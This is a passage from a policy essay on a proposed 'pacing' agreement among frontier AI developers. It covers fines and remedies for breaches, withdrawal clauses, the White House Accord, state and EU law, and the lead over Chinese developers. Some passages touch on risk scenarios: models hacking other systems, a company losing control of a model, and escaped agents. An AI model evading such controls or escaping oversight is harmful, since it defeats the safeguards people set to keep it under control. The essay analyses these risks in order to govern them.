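These remedies greatly reduce the fine needed to deter a breach. Suppose 40 days of early use, from day 20 to day 60, are worth the $3 billion in the earlier example, or $75 million a day. If the company has to stop on day 35, it has gained 15 days, worth $1.1 billion. Restarting the waiting period that day delays permitted use from day 60 to day 95, which costs the company $2.6 billion. The table assumes a 50% chance that evaluators discover the breach on day 35 and a 50% chance that nobody ever discovers it.

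| Remedy besides the fine | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| None; the early use continues to day 60 | $6 billion |
| The use stops on day 35 | $4.1 billion |
| The use stops and the 60 days start again | $1.5 billion |
| The use stops, the 60 days start again and the company deletes everything it made with the model | $0.4 billion |

So the 3% fine of $1.8 billion would be enough if the company also had to stop and wait again. The calculation assumes that every day of early use is worth the same. If the first few days are worth the most, stopping on day 35 takes away less of the gain, and the fine has to be higher.

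The other signatories learn of the finding on day 57, and each must decide separately how to respond. A rival that gives 90 days' notice of withdrawal that day can leave on day 147. By then the violator will have long since served its extra wait, so leaving over this one breach makes little sense. If the violator refuses the remedy, leaving makes more sense, and the agreement could cut everyone's notice period to 14 days. But a clause that lets companies leave sooner because of a rival's conduct adds to the antitrust risk.

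An agreement that releases everyone as soon as one company is caught breaching it could end because of an evaluator's mistake, though it would be simpler and the threat would be stronger. If evaluators wrongly report a breach in 2% of their monthly verdicts, there will be a false report every ten months on average among five signatories, and the agreement would probably not last a year.

### Clauses for disputes, emergencies, review and withdrawal

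1. Disputes. A signatory that contests a reported breach stops the disputed use until a panel decides. The outside body appoints three panel members who have not worked for a signatory or owned its shares in the past three years. The panel may read everything the evaluators read, and decides within 21 days of the notice. If the signatory failed to keep a required log, the panel may assume that the missing entries would have confirmed the breach. An appeal does not delay the remedy.
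2. Emergencies. With the evaluators' approval, a signatory may use a model during its waiting period to repair a dangerous flaw or stop an attack. The approval lapses after 72 hours unless the evaluators renew it, and nothing the model produces may enter the training of a later model. If evaluators report that a signatory has lost control of a model, the outside body may order it to suspend the model and any related training for up to 14 days.
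3. Review. The outside body reviews every limit twice a year and may tighten it on 30 days' notice. It may loosen a limit only after publishing its reasons and waiting 90 days. A looser limit never applies to a model that a signatory has already registered.
4. Withdrawal. A signatory may withdraw on 90 days' public notice, but not while a panel is considering a breach by that signatory. Every model it registers before the notice expires must complete its waiting period. Evaluators keep their access until then, and the outside body returns the deposit six months later if no breach has come to light.

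The review clause sets strict conditions for loosening limits because companies weakened their earlier pledges to pause. A company can still escape a limit by withdrawing, but it must do so openly and give three months' notice.

The notice period has to be longer than the waiting period. With 30 days' notice and no rule about registered models, a company could finish a powerful model, give notice of withdrawal the same day and use the model for capability research a month before the waiting period ends. The agreement also has no expiry date, because companies that know when cooperation ends have a reason to start racing before then.

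The rule against leaving during an investigation needs a limit, or a series of weak complaints could keep a company in the agreement indefinitely. The panel's 21-day deadline provides one, as long as the outside body dismisses complaints that repeat old evidence.

### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. It is the closest thing to a joint commitment that the leading American developers have. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes nearly all of the text, which fits on a single page. Each company promises four layers of control:

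- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models don't hack other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. It contains no computing cap, waiting period or capability threshold, and a company doesn't have to stop training while it fixes a problem. A company could double its rate of progress and still comply if its controls worked as intended. The text also makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", so the companies have no obligations to each other. Nvidia's signature could have helped with verification, because inspectors would need its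 chip sales records, but none of the four layers covers chips.

The accord doesn't name a penalty either. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", and that the companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised to. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the FTC might be able to enforce it, since the agency can act against companies that break public promises. But the accord doesn't define "robust" controls, so a breach would be hard to prove. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, only for violating an order that follows from it. The penalty in the deterrence formula is therefore close to zero for a first breach.

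The companies and the administration's AI task force added dates to the accord on 3 December. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

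In January, outsiders should be able to check whether each company has named an auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method, so they will learn much less about what an auditor's approval means. The companies have promised to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could eventually include the common tests that a pacing agreement needs.

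BetaKit reports that the companies that signed the "Paris call" also agreed to shut down their systems when things go wrong, which is closer to a duty to stop. It is just as unclear how anyone would enforce this promise.

### What governments can enforce, and what they might

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Strongest power | Limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Passed | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | None |
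| EU AI Act | In force | Fines of up to 3% of revenue; removing a model from the market | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July | Emergency restrictions | None outside an emergency |
| Amodei's five principles | Not yet a bill | Blocking release, training or internal use | Wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Pause on advanced development until federal rules exist |

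California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same maximum for a first violation. For a company with $60 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about nine minutes of revenue.

SB 53 could still be useful because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a signatory wrote its 60-day wait into its framework, the attorney general could sue over a breach. The fine would be trivial, but a court's finding would be harder to dismiss than an evaluator's report. The company could drop the commitment by amending the framework and publishing its reasons.

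Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too, but the lead sponsors of all three state laws don't consider them sufficient. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that they would negotiate jointly and third parties would verify. The sponsors present it as an addition to legislation because they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act.

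The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models, fine their developers, and restrict or recall models from the EU market. Losing European customers could cost a company far more than the 3% fine. But these powers mainly cover models that companies offer in the EU, so the Commission has little control over a model that an American company uses only for its own research.

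Under Amodei's proposal, officials could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. Mynavi News reports that he wants them to follow defined procedures, and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes the halt as temporary. He also thinks that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. The same principle makes sense for a private agreement, since a company can observe every waiting period and still release a badly tested model.

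The bills that have industry support are narrower. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by the commentator amuse, describes the FRONTIER Act, whose regulatory provisions OpenAI's lobbyists have backed. The act would require the largest developers to hire verification organisations, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safety frameworks were adequate, including for internal use. The government could impose emergency restrictions only for an imminent catastrophic risk.

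Anthropic's draft bill from October set a similar threshold. According to the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, the bill defined catastrophic risk as materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. Using a model on day 20 of a 60-day wait wouldn't meet this definition, so a government that could act only against catastrophic risk couldn't enforce the wait.

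Cato wants a high, precise threshold because an administration could use a vague one to shut down models whose output it dislikes. That is a good reason, and the sudden order that took Anthropic's models offline in June makes the fear more credible. But a limit on pace can be precise. Whether a company used a model before day 60 is a question of fact, so officials would have much less room to abuse a power that depends on it. Cato also wants the government to defend any shutdown before a judge. A law could let officials order a 14-day stop immediately and require a judge's approval to extend it.

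The Sanders-Casar bill would slow development more than any waiting period. Sanders said that when racing towards a cliff "you hit the brakes" (Common Dreams, 2026). If the bill passed, there would be little need for a pacing agreement until the federal rules were ready. Inspectors would still need ways to find hidden training runs, and the rules would have to settle many of the same questions about limits and tests as a pacing agreement.

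The Business Times argues that the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely. Cato points out that any bill also has to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Both are probably right, which suggests the first federal law will be closer to the FRONTIER Act than to Amodei's principles.

### American companies that don't sign

A leading American developer could well stay out of an agreement, and that could undo most of what the others achieve. Mark Zuckerberg told the labs in September to police themselves without a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker, and Google has kept releasing models.

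Signatories can do little about a company that does not sign. If they agreed not to deal with it, they would risk an antitrust case for a group boycott. Its customers, insurers and lenders can each separately ask for the same audits that signatories accept, and the government can make those audits a condition of its contracts. These methods work slowly and are most effective on companies that sell to large organisations.

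New entrants raise a different problem, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. Cato asks what would happen if a new frontier lab ignored the accord, and sees only a chance that courts might come to treat the accord's terms as standard practice. A law can bind companies that don't exist yet, but a badly chosen threshold could leave them out. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties apply only to companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A well-funded lab that used its models only to build better ones would have no revenue from them, so it could stay below the revenue threshold indefinitely. People worried about recursive self-improvement should watch that kind of company. A threshold based on computing power or test results would include it.

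### How long a slowdown could last before others catch up

Chinese developers are the non-signatories that critics of pacing mention most. Estimates of how far behind they are range from a couple of months to a year:

- Amodei wrote in November that American frontier labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.
- By Anthropic's account, GLM-5.3 took about six months to nearly match Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits, or eight months counted from when Anthropic first had models of that class.
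- Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, was 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index, Freedom Bunker reports. Astra had come out two months earlier.

The shortest estimate is the least reliable for this purpose. It comes from a single index and compares public models, but people familiar with OpenAI and Anthropic say that both have far more capable unreleased models. The six-to-twelve-month range seems the best available, but Amodei has a stake in the answer, and nobody has published an independent estimate based on internal models.

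If the signatories slow down and Chinese developers don't, the signatories' lead shrinks by the progress they give up. At half speed, they give up half a month of progress every month, so a six-month lead lasts twelve months. The 9% row is the earlier estimate for a 60-day waiting period, which was based on invented research speeds.

| Signatories' progress | Two-month lead lasts | Six-month lead lasts | Twelve-month lead lasts |
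|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half speed | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 25% slower | 8 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 9% slower | 22 months | 67 months | 133 months |

A 60-day waiting period therefore uses up little of the lead, and Anthropic's six-week training delay used up at most about a quarter of a six-month lead. But every month of delay shortens the lead by a month, even if the signatories slow down gradually. In September Amodei hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research without giving up the American lead. With a lead of six to twelve months, the companies can't gain that much time unless Chinese developers slow down too.

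Companies that do not sign might still slow down somewhat. Followers learn from the leaders' published research and train on their models' answers, so they have less to copy when the leaders slow down. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and doubts China would push the frontier much further after catching up. But a Chinese developer that automated its own research could speed up while the signatories waited.

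If the agreement let the signatories give up half of a six-month lead, they could work at half speed for six months. The outside body could estimate the gap every quarter by running the same secret tests on the best downloadable Chinese models. If the gap fell below the agreed minimum, this should lead to a review of the limits but not automatically end the agreement, because automatic termination would give any signatory that wanted to leave a reason to exaggerate what Chinese models can do.

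Models with published weights also limit what a slowdown can achieve. During the waiting period, a signatory could not use its own new model for research, but it could download a Chinese model that was nearly as good. The agreement should therefore apply the waiting period to every model above the same capability level, whoever made it.

### Export controls and talks with China

Amodei wants to extend the US lead over China by restricting exports. He and OpenAI support three bills that lawmakers may add to this year's defence bill. According to The Business Times, the measures would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, restrict the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that a longer lead would give the US more time to manage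 risks and more leverage in negotiations. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but think extending the lead is worthwhile either way.

The main objection is that the same policy makes China less likely to cooperate. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports Chinese concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop China from catching up. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". This is partly propaganda, but Amodei does propose to slow the frontier while keeping the lead, and China has little reason to accept those terms.

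Export controls also take time to work. They don't affect chips that Chinese companies already own, and they don't stop those companies from training on American models' answers. Tracking chips may be the most useful of the three measures for pacing because, unlike a ban on sales, it would produce records that help inspectors check an international agreement later.

Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

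The comparison with missile treaties is only partly convincing. Each side could count the other's missile silos from satellites, but methods for checking a rival state's AI training are still years away. A country might also gain a great deal by secretly automating its AI research, whereas secretly building a few extra missiles gained it little. The speed limit would therefore need better verification than the missile treaties had, and the trials of power meters and partial re-running would have to come first.

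So far, the American and Chinese governments have agreed only on measures short of pacing. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. The hotline would let each side warn the other about escaped agents without requiring inspections or a slowdown. Trump has rejected pacing, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". An agreement between American companies should therefore assume that Chinese developers will continue at full speed, and set limits that make sense under that assumption.
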